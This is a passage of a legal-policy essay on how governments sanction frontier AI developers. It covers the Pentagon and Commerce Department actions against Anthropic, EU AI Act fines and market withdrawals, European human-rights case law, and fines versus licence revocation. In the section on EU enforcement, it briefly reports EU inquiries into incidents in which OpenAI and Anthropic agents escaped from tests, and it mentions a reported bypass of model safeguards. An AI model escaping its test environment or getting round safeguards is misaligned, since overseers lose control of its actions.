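Judge Lin ruled against the government-wide ban, Hegseth's ban on private dealings and the section 3252 designation, and her ruling appears to stand as of December 2026. The government appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but that court does not seem to have ruled before the final judgment replaced the injunction. In October, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026)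 reported no further action in the California case.

The section 4713 designation also stands. It keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) explained that other federal agencies can still use Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once". When an official has two overlapping powers, a court ruling against the use of one can leave him able to achieve much of what he wanted through the other.

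### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

The second action was a letter from the Commerce Department about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter as secret, sent without warning, and made public when Bloomberg printed it four days later. The letter told Anthropic that the company now needed a licence to export the models or to release them to any foreign national, including one living in the United States.

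Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to stop sales to particular customers in China. The department had never used one so broadly.

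Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, including Americans. An online service doesn't usually know its users' nationalities, so withdrawing the models from everyone was probably the only quick way to be sure of complying. The order was also awkward inside the company, because foreign employees without permanent residence counted as foreign nationals.

Anthropic said officials were concerned about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards. It described the weaknesses as minor and common to other developers' models. The company had an interest in saying so, and the government published no findings that would let anyone check the claim. Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out because of the earlier Pentagon dispute. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation makes that suspicion more reasonable, but it concerned a different decision and doesn't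 prove the motives of Commerce officials.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. The department lifted them on 30 June after it and Anthropic agreed on new guardrails, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. The settlement returned the models to customers sooner than most hearings would have, but without a ruling on whether the order was justified.

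### Whether the order was lawful

The letter cited two provisions, and neither fits it well. Section 744.22 of the export regulations deals with military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered a Canadian student as well as a Chinese spy. Harvard Law Review points out that the order also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would assist.

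The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, fits more closely because it lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. But the same section requires the government to identify those technologies first, through a process that includes public notice and comment. If the department had not done this for frontier models, it skipped a step that Congress required.

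It is also unclear whether using a model online counts as an export. Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Users of Fable receive only answers to prompts, not its weights or code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

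The government's best reply is that users can take something valuable away through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic would have trouble denying this, because it has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do it. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

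Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote about the order in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, has suggested another theory, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That could justify blocking certain answers. It is harder to defend this order with that theory, because the order restricted the models as a whole and named no such items.

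Legion Legaltech, another company, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, it argued that online access is not an export and that the models and their answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected in the separate law on economic sanctions. After the department lifted the order a week later, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion would then have to show a real prospect that the department would issue such an order again.

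### Why export law gives so little procedure

Judge Lin could examine the Pentagon's reasons because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts most export-control decisions from that Act. The exemption removes public comment on new rules, the notice and chance to fix violations in section 558(c), and the ordinary right to court review. Congress wanted the government to be able to change export controls quickly and without explaining intelligence to a judge.

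A company can appeal to the Commerce Department Under Secretary who runs the export bureau, but the order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. The company can also apply for the licence that the order requires, though the bureau that issued the order decides both the appeal and the application.

The statute requires more procedure before a fine than before a licence requirement. The department can impose a civil penalty for an export violation only after notice and an opportunity for a trial-type hearing on the record. If Anthropic had ignored the letter, it could have demanded a hearing before an administrative law judge over the resulting fine, but it had no such right before losing two products. Congress presumably saw a licence requirement as a general rule about trade and a fine as punishment of a particular company. An "is informed" letter blurs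 that distinction because it is a rule that applies to one company.

Courts can still hear a claim that the department exceeded its statutory powers, but the test is hard to meet. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company made this claim after the department restricted American exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit refused an injunction because such a challenger must show that officials violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Legion's argument about the meaning of "release" might persuade a court reading the regulations afresh and still fail this test. If the department did skip notice and comment, that would be a better argument.

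A developer could also bring constitutional claims, because nothing in section 4821 expressly bars them and courts are reluctant to infer that Congress meant to. The developer would then have to identify what it had lost. The government would cite *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), in which the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. The developer would answer that it already owned the model and had contracts with customers inside the United States. Judge Lin's reasoning about reputation would help less, since the department didn't publish its letter or call Anthropic a saboteur.

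### Secret evidence

Even if a developer shows a protected interest, the government may say that its evidence is too sensitive to disclose. The leading case is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace where the Navy trained. The committee, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had presented its case to officials without seeing the evidence against it.

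The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure leading up to it. Ralls was entitled to notice of the action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government could withhold the classified evidence.

The Ninth Circuit required a little more in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012). The Treasury had frozen an Oregon charity's assets and designated it as a supporter of terrorism. The court let the Treasury rely on classified evidence, but said it should have given the charity fuller reasons and considered ways to share more of the evidence, such as writing an unclassified summary or showing the material to a lawyer with a security clearance. The court still left the designation in place because it decided that better procedure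 would not have changed the result.

These cases suggest that Anthropic should at least have received a summary of the Commerce Department's concern and a chance to answer it. The usual reason for secrecy is weaker when the evidence is a flaw in a company's own product, since the company needs the details to repair it. Officials would have a better reason to withhold intelligence about who was exploiting the flaw. Even then, the government could have briefed cleared employees, because Anthropic already held a Top Secret facility clearance.

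### The case for acting quickly

The argument for acting first is stronger for the June letter than for the March designation. The Pentagon was ending a relationship over six months. Commerce was dealing with models that the public could use that day, and if the safeguards had failed, somebody could have obtained dangerous help within hours. The developer can restore access to a model later, but nobody can recall information that a user has already copied. Just Security criticises the secrecy but concedes that Commerce may have only one-off private orders to use unless the government adopts wider safety rules.

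Londoño's criticism from the Cato Institute, that the order came without published reasons or a proper appeal, doesn't fully answer this. The department could have sent the letter on 12 June and published its reasons later. It is harder to say whether it had time to speak to Anthropic first.

The earlier invented figures suggest that even a short exchange can be worthwhile. At $20 million a day, an 18-day shutdown costs the developer $360 million. If one day of questions and answers cuts the chance of a mistaken order by five percentage points, it saves an expected $18 million, less perhaps $200,000 for the exchange. The delay costs more than it saves only if it raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by about 0.18 percentage points or more. An official who had just watched a model's safeguards fail might honestly believe that waiting was that risky.

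Such an official could still send the order at once, with the evidence attached, and hear the developer's response the next day. That conversation would have been a good time to examine Anthropic's claim that other models had the same weakness. If the claim was true, the department had either restricted the wrong thing or left several equally dangerous models on the market.

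## Fines, market bans and the right to be heard in Europe

European regulators have a law written for AI, unlike the US officials who acted against Anthropic. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine the company behind a general-purpose AI model or have the model taken off the EU market. Developers don't need a licence to sell there, so removing a model from the market is the closest the EU has to revocation. The Commission has held both powers since 2 August 2026.

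### The two powers

The European Commission's online text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act, answering a request for information inadequately, refusing access to a model for an evaluation, or failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. To impose a fine, it must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

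*Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In practice this is an order, since the developer can be fined for refusing. The Commission can demand risk-reduction measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but it can demand withdrawal wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this makes withdrawal easier to justify than risk reduction, even though it is the harsher measure. The EU principle of proportionality should correct this, because a court would ask whether a lighter measure would have worked.

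A fine may not be enough to make a developer obey a withdrawal order. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined at most €300 million. If it would lose €5 million a day by leaving the EU market, that fine equals 60 days of losses, so defying a longer ban could be cheaper than obeying it, unless the Commission could fine the company again. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally accrue until a company complies, but only in explaining how to set the amount. The sentence that gives the Commission its power to impose penalties refers only to fines.

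### Procedure before a fine

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers did.

The Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings, which set out the accusation. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission may extend the deadline for a good reason and may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence.

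The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing, whereas EU competition law provides for one before a hearing officer who is independent of the investigators. Without an oral hearing, a developer would find it hard to answer a case that depended on whether its contractor was telling the truth.

The developer can ask to see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the other documents in the file without redactions, but they may not share them with the company. Nobody outside the Commission sees its internal documents.

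These rules protect other companies' secrets but sacrifice some accuracy, since the engineers who built a model may be the people most likely to notice a mistake in someone else's test of it. The Commission may also require a developer to turn off any logging that could record how officials use its model during an evaluation. This presumably stops the developer from learning the test and training the model to pass it, but it also means the developer can't use its own records to check how the evaluators reached their result. The Commission could solve this by putting a full record of the prompts and answers in the file after testing.

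The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Some steps, such as a request for information, restart that period, but the total can't normally exceed ten years. Time spent in court doesn't count. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's General Court within two months, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase one, which makes it somewhat risky to appeal with a weak case. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the duty to pay. In competition cases, however, the Commission lets companies provide a bank guarantee while they litigate, which works like a compliance bond posted after the alleged breach.

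### Procedure before a market ban

The AI Act applies a procedure from product-safety law to measures under Article 93, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* sets out. That procedure, in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), requires the authority to state its exact grounds, tell the company how to challenge the measure, and give it at least 10 working days to respond beforehand. In an urgent case, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company "as soon as possible" and review the measure promptly. Article 18 sets no deadline in days for either step.

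The EU has set out more procedure for fining a developer than for withdrawing its product from the market. The implementing regulation's 21-day period and rules on the file apply to fines but not to withdrawals. A developer facing a withdrawal could still rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right to be heard before an adverse individual measure is taken and a right to see their file.

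| | Fine (Article 101) | Market measure (Article 93) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | At least 21 days | At least 10 working days, unless urgent |
| Access to the file | Detailed rules, after preliminary findings | General right under the Charter |
| Action before a hearing | No | Yes, if urgent |
| Power of the court | Cancel, reduce or increase the fine | Annul the measure |
| Effect of a court challenge | Payment still due; guarantee possible in competition practice | Measure stays in force unless a judge suspends it |

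The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act, meaning that the evidence supports the accusation on first examination. The regulation sets no maximum duration for these measures, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days.

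A developer might argue that the Commission can't use procedural rules to give itself a new power to order interim measures. The Commission made the regulation under provisions that let it set "detailed arrangements", and Articles 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures. The Commission would reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. No court has ruled on this.

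A developer may be able to avoid a ban by negotiating. The Commission's AI Office may begin a "structured dialogue" before requesting a measure, though the developer has no right to one. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen fine proceedings if the developer breaks the promise. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this process with competition cases that companies settle by changing their conduct, without a finding that they broke the law.

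Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the Act's statement that the Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act, with unlimited jurisdiction over penalties. The EU courts can therefore examine the facts, law and proportionality of an order to withdraw a model from the market and annul it, but they can't replace it with a milder one. A developer that wants the order suspended while the case is pending must show an arguable case and urgent, irreparable harm, and the judge also weighs the public interest. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival, and Anthropic could show such a threat more easily than Google.

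### Enforcement so far

By December 2026 the European Commission had neither fined a developer nor ordered a model off the market. In its guidance on the start of enforcement, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough.

The AI Office took the first formal step in late August, when it sent leading developers a set of questions about safety and security, and more than 30 companies a set about training data and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to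 ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

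The incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts some research, so it may not cover them. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. That theory might support a fine for past conduct, but it would be a weaker basis for a withdrawal, because a company can't withdraw a model it has never released. The Commission might still try to restrict a later launch.

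*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several groups and researchers ask for the full range of enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. Staffing may be the more immediate limit on enforcement. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising AI models by 2030, and describes the current unit for the riskiest models as small.

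The EU's enforcement against social media platforms is a rough guide to how long a case might take. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

### When a fine counts as criminal

The European Convention on Human Rights underlies these procedures and binds 46 countries, including the UK and every EU member state. Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing before an independent court to anyone facing a criminal charge or a dispute over "civil rights and obligations". The guarantees are stronger in criminal cases, so governments might be tempted to classify a punishment as non-criminal.

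The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), a case about conscripts punished for breaches of military discipline. The court looks at three things:

1. how national law classifies the offence;
2. the nature of the offence;
3. the severity of the penalty the person risks.

The nature of the offence or the severity of the possible penalty can make a case criminal even if national law calls it something else. In Engel and Others v. the Netherlands, Dutch law treated soldiers' offences as disciplinary, but the European Court of Human Rights held that the risk of several months in a punishment unit made some of the charges criminal.

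The European Court of Human Rights applied the same reasoning to a company in *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011). Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini €6 million for anti-competitive conduct in the market for diabetes tests. The court held that the fine was criminal under Article 6 because it was severe and meant to punish and deter. The authority could still impose it if a court with "full jurisdiction" could afterwards review the facts and the law and overturn the decision in every respect. The majority found that the Italian courts had carried out such a review, but a dissenting judge thought they had deferred too much to the authority's technical judgments. An AI developer would make the same complaint if a court accepted the Commission's view of a model's dangers without examining the evaluations that supported that view.

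The Commission's fines would very probably count as criminal under *Engel*. The EU hasn't joined the Convention, but its Charter contains equivalent rights. In *KME Germany v. Commission* (2011), the Court of Justice said that judges may not use the Commission's discretion to avoid a thorough review of the law and the facts. But the judges don't hold a de novo trial. Their "unlimited jurisdiction" covers the amount of the fine, and the company has to show what is wrong with the finding that it broke the law.

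The lack of an oral hearing inside the Commission is probably lawful too. In *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), the human rights court accepted a small tax surcharge imposed without an oral hearing, saying that the criminal guarantees need not apply with full strictness outside the "hard core" of criminal law. A fine of €1.5 billion is far more severe, but the company could have an oral hearing in the General Court.

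### Withdrawing a licence

The Swedish company Tre Traktörer ran a restaurant in Helsingborg. In 1983 the county authorities withdrew its alcohol licence after finding problems in its accounts, and the restaurant closed. The company could complain to other officials but not to a court. In *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that the lack of court review breached Article 6, because the licence gave the company a civil right to trade on its terms.

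The court also treated the economic interests in the restaurant as property, since the licence was one of the main conditions for running the business. The company was entitled to a court hearing, but the court found that Sweden had not violated the company's property rights. The state was controlling how the company used its property, had wide freedom in regulating alcohol, and had struck a fair enough balance even though the measure was severe.

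Judicial review of a civil case can be narrower than *Menarini* requires for a fine. In *Bryan v. United Kingdom* (1995), the human rights court accepted a planning decision that judges could review only on points of law, because an inspector had already held a fair hearing. But in *Capital Bank v. Bulgaria* (2005), it found violations of the rights to a court and to property. The central bank had revoked a bank's licence for insolvency without hearing the bank first, and the Bulgarian courts then treated the finding of insolvency as binding.

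Europe and the United States both provide the strongest judicial protection against punitive fines and allow weaker review of decisions about licences. For fines, the protection comes from judges with full powers of review in Europe and, after *Jarkesy*, often from a jury in the United States.

The first step differs more. A US legislature may be able to prevent a property interest from arising by letting officials revoke a licence at will, as *Roth* implies. In *Tre Traktörer*, the authorities' discretion didn't stop the licence from creating a civil right, because they still had to use that discretion lawfully. A European government would therefore find it harder to avoid a court hearing by writing discretion into its licensing law. The civil right is even clearer for a developer facing withdrawal of its model from the EU market, since it was free to sell the model without permission.

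### The British financial regulator

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses almost the same procedure to fine a firm as it ordinarily uses to cancel a firm's permission to operate. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it must first send the firm a warning notice that gives reasons and at least 14 days to respond. The firm can see the evidence the FCA relies on and material that might undermine the FCA's case. Someone who didn't gather the evidence must take part in the decision.

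If the FCA goes ahead, it sends a decision notice. The firm has 28 days to take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. The FCA can't collect the fine or cancel the permission until that period has passed and any tribunal case and appeal have finished. A British firm therefore automatically gets the delay that Alpine Securities had to sue for. The Act once barred the FCA's predecessor from both fining a firm and withdrawing its authorisation for the same breach.

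In an emergency the FCA can restrict a firm at once by sending a supervisory notice with reasons. The firm can respond afterwards and go to the tribunal, which can suspend the restriction if doing so wouldn't harm the consumers or markets the restriction protects. In June 2020 the FCA used a similar power over electronic-money firms to order Wirecard's British subsidiary to stop its regulated activities after its German parent collapsed. Customers of several payment apps lost access to their money until the FCA lifted the order a few days later. An order against a widely used AI model could likewise cut off people who use it through other companies' products.

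The tribunal hears the case afresh and can consider evidence the FCA never saw. In a disciplinary case, such as one over a fine, it decides the right penalty. But if the FCA has cancelled a permission or banned a person from the industry, the tribunal can only dismiss the challenge or tell the FCA to reconsider in light of the tribunal's findings.

Tariq Carrimjee, an investment manager, faced both. In 2015 the tribunal upheld his £89,004 fine but sent the FCA's decision to ban him back for reconsideration. The FCA then chose a narrower ban, which the tribunal upheld the next year. This compromise seems sensible for AI too. Judges can establish whether a developer misled its regulator and how much it should pay, but they may be less able to decide which conditions would let it continue safely.

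### Letting one body investigate and decide

The Commission's combined role has advantages over the FCC's procedure. The officials who investigate a developer can use what they learn to choose between a promise, a fine and a withdrawal. They don't have to persuade a separate justice ministry to sue, and a developer can't put off paying simply by waiting for a trial.

But officials who have spent two years building a case may find it hard to admit they were wrong, and the Commission's AI procedure has no equivalent of the FCA's rule on fresh decision-makers. The Commission also has political interests. Bloomberg notes that an investigation could increase tension with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using technology laws against American companies. The Commission negotiates with his government on trade, so it might go easy on a developer to get a deal or press harder when talks fail.

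Courts can correct the result, but slowly. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the annulment of that fine did not become final until 2024. Intel stayed in business throughout and could get its money back.

A company that has to give something up can be worse off even if it wins in court quickly. In 2001 the Commission blocked Schneider Electric's takeover of a rival, Legrand, after Schneider had bought the shares. The General Court annulled the decision a year later, partly because the Commission hadn't stated one of its objections clearly enough for Schneider to have a proper chance to reply. Schneider still sold Legrand and claimed about €1.7 billion in damages, but the Court of Justice allowed it to recover only some of the costs of the reopened merger procedure.

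The EU's arrangement is defensible for fines as long as judges examine the technical evidence closely, but court review can't make up for a poor procedure before a withdrawal. The Commission could reduce this risk without new legislation by giving developers the same 21 days and access to the file before a non-urgent withdrawal as before a fine. The 10 working days in Article 18 are a minimum, so it can allow more. It could also have officials from outside the investigation check the case, and give every interim ban an end date.

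## Should money sanctions be kept apart from the right to operate?

A coal operator can forfeit its bond and keep its mining permit, while Britain's financial regulator can now fine a firm and cancel its permission for the same breach. A legislature that licensed frontier developers would have to decide how closely to connect financial penalties to the loss of a licence. It could make revocation automatic whenever the state took any part of a developer's bond, or it could let a developer pay repeated penalties without risking its licence.

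### The case for separation

A fine punishes a company for something it has already done, whereas revocation is meant to prevent future harm. Suppose the developer whose contractor had access to its weights really did leave the account open for three months, but has since replaced its security team and moved the weights to machines that no contractor can reach. It may deserve a large fine, but closing it would protect nobody. Another developer might have obeyed every rule and still be unfit to continue because it can no longer afford to guard its servers. The regulator would then have good reason to restrict its licence, even though there was no breach to fine.

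The distinction between fines and licence revocation is useful because it determines what the agency has to prove. To impose a fine, the agency must prove what happened at the time, whereas to revoke a licence it must prove that the company is unfit to hold one now. The distinction isn't perfect, since fines also deter future breaches and a company that loses its licence will feel punished.

A wrongful money sanction is also much cheaper to correct than a wrongful suspension. In the earlier illustration, a wrongful draw on a bond cost the developer $8 million, while a wrongful 90-day suspension cost it $1.8 billion.

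Separation also lets an agency deal with small breaches quickly. Suppose a late safety report carries a fixed charge of $50,000, and each charge also adds one percentage point to the chance that the developer eventually loses a licence worth $2 billion. The expected cost of each charge is then about $20 million, or 400 times its face value. The developer will spend on lawyers to match, and the agency will no longer be able to settle a missed deadline by exchanging letters.

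A regulator whose only sanction is revocation may never use it. The developer in the earlier bond example had $2 billion in assets and a 50% chance of getting caught if it skipped a security measure. Skipping the measure was worth about $20 million to the developer, after allowing for its own extra exposure to a disaster. If losing its licence would cost it the whole $2 billion, the threat of revocation deters it as long as the developer expects the regulator to revoke in more than 2% of detected cases. A regulator that would never close one of only five developers over an open account doesn't meet even that low threshold. A $100 million penalty that the regulator is sure to collect would be a better deterrent.

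### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite developed the best-known theory of how light and heavy sanctions should fit together. They describe an "enforcement pyramid" with persuasion at the wide base, warnings and fines above it, and loss of the licence at the top. A company moves up the pyramid if it keeps refusing to comply. In the chapter *The Benign Big Gun*, they argue that regulators can "speak softly" when they have a severe sanction available, provided they also have a range of lesser ones.

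The theory builds on work by the political scientist John Scholz, who treated regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. A company and its regulator both do better if the company complies and the regulator is flexible than if the company evades the rules and the regulator punishes everything. But each can gain in the short run by exploiting the other's cooperation. Scholz recommended tit for tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the company cheats, punishes it promptly, and cooperates again once the company complies.

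Braithwaite reached a similar view by interviewing executives and watching inspections in industries such as coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. Some nursing homes agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Others talked about responsibility and did little. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades, while one that mostly punishes spends its time in court instead of inspecting and loses the goodwill of people who wanted to comply. An engineer at an AI company might tell a cooperative regulator about a near miss the same afternoon. If the report could lead the regulator to revoke the company's licence, lawyers would probably rewrite it first.

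The pyramid supports separate sanctions, but it also connects them. Braithwaite's online summary, *Responsive regulation*, describes a presumption in favour of trying the lower levels until they fail, and says that the visible ability to escalate encourages cooperation at the bottom. A law that forbade the regulator to go from fines to revocation would remove the top level of the pyramid.

Tit for tat has a weakness when a single breach can be catastrophic. Scholz considered it an advantage that a regulator using this strategy loses only once to a company that always cheats. Losing once hardly matters if the breach is a late report. But if the breach lets somebody steal the weights of a dangerous model, punishing the company next time won't get the weights back. The regulator would then have to start near the top of the pyramid, with the kind of emergency suspension the FRONTIER Act proposes.

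Escalation also gives officials a lot of discretion, which they may use to make private deals in an industry with only a handful of licensees. Braithwaite proposes involving a third party, because he thinks regulation involving only the state and business will be "captured and corrupted by money power". For AI, the third party might be an organisation representing customers or a safety group with the right to see why the regulator chose a fine.

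### When a fine becomes a price

Critics of separation worry that a rich company will treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Their favourite evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in which fines made parents break a rule more often. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when a parent was late.

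For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels per child (about $2.70) for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and less than a babysitter charged for an hour. The other four centres made no change. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine, and the researchers counted for four more weeks.

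| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled in the centres with the fine, and they stayed high after the fine had gone.

One explanation is that parents felt guilty about imposing on the teachers until the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer another explanation that is more relevant to licensing. Parents at first didn't know how the owner would react to repeated lateness. She might eventually exclude the child, so they were careful. When she introduced a small fine, they concluded that a fine was the worst they had to fear. Removing it didn't change their minds.

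If that is right, a law that completely separated fines from licences would have the same effect as the note on the day-care centre's board. Developers would conclude that paying was the worst that could happen. A regulator could avoid this by stating in each penalty notice that further breaches might lead to a licence review.

Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell which explanation was correct, and they accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Their experiment was small, and parents are not much like companies with compliance departments. In later online surveys by other researchers about a similar day-care situation, fines made respondents less willing to be late, and removing the fines returned their willingness to its original level. Survey answers are weaker evidence of behaviour than attendance records, but these results are a reason not to expect fines to backfire in general.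 The more cautious lesson is that a small fine can fail badly when people previously feared something worse.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the largest developers. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes.

The penalty would be a larger share of profit than of revenue, though, because an AI developer spends much of its revenue on computing. If its profit margin were 5%, the same $1 million would be about 16% of a day's profit. Penalties can also add up. A developer that broke its safety framework in 40 ways could owe $40 million if a court agreed that these were 40 separate violations.

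It is more useful to compare the fine with what the company gained from the breach. A developer probably gains very little by filing an incident report two days late, so a fine of $1 million may be plenty. A developer that could gain $20 million by skipping a security measure, with a 50% chance of getting caught, would need to expect a fine of more than $40 million to be deterred.

If a fine is too small, a legislature can raise it without involving the licence. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $1.4 billion for Anthropic at the May rate, or 11 days' revenue. But if a developer believed that reaching some capability before its rivals was worth $100 billion, a fine large enough to change its mind might exceed both what it could pay and what the courts would allow. Only a threat to its right to operate would then deter it.

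### Automatic revocation

Repeated forfeitures can also be evidence that a company is unfit to hold a licence. One late report may be an accident, but a developer that has forfeited money three times for the same security failure has shown that it can't or won't fix the problem. Some legislatures have turned this reasoning into a formula.

Illinois, for example, revoked the licence of any driver who had collected three suspensions within ten years, and gave the driver a full hearing only afterwards. A truck driver named Love challenged the scheme, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Dixon v. Love* (1977). Love could have contested each of the traffic charges behind his suspensions in court, so there was little left to dispute when the state counted the suspensions. He also hadn't used his right to an administrative hearing, which officials had to schedule within 20 days of a written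 request.

Congress might cite *Dixon* to support a rule that a developer loses its licence after, say, three forfeitures in five years. The comparison would be fair only if the developer had been able to contest each forfeiture properly. Companies often pay small sums to avoid a dispute, and a developer that had paid three charges of $50,000 without admitting anything might lose a business worth billions as a result. Losing a driving licence is also usually less serious than closing a company.

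Revocation after a single forfeiture would be much harder to justify. A written exchange may be enough procedure before the state draws $4 million from a bond to pay for an investigation. If the developer would also lose its licence, the same exchange would almost certainly not be enough under *Mathews*. The agency would then have to hold a full hearing before every draw, which would remove the bond's main advantage.

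An automatic rule would also make bonds more expensive. A surety that pays a claim expects to recover the money from the developer, but a developer that has just lost its licence has no income to repay it with, so the surety would charge more or demand more collateral. An official who thought a developer should pay for an investigation but stay in business might also decide not to draw on the bond.

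### Suspension for failing to post or top up a bond

A regulator might instead suspend a developer that doesn't pay what it owes. The closest case is *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities in Georgia. A five-year-old rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000 for her injuries. Because Bell had no insurance, Georgia told him to deposit $5,000 as security, produce a release from the family, or lose his licence.

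Bell asked for a hearing and tried to show that the accident wasn't his fault. The official refused to consider this, because the only relevant questions were whether he had been in an accident and whether he had met the law's requirements. A local court then found him not at fault and stopped the suspension, but the state appeals court reversed, holding that fault was irrelevant.

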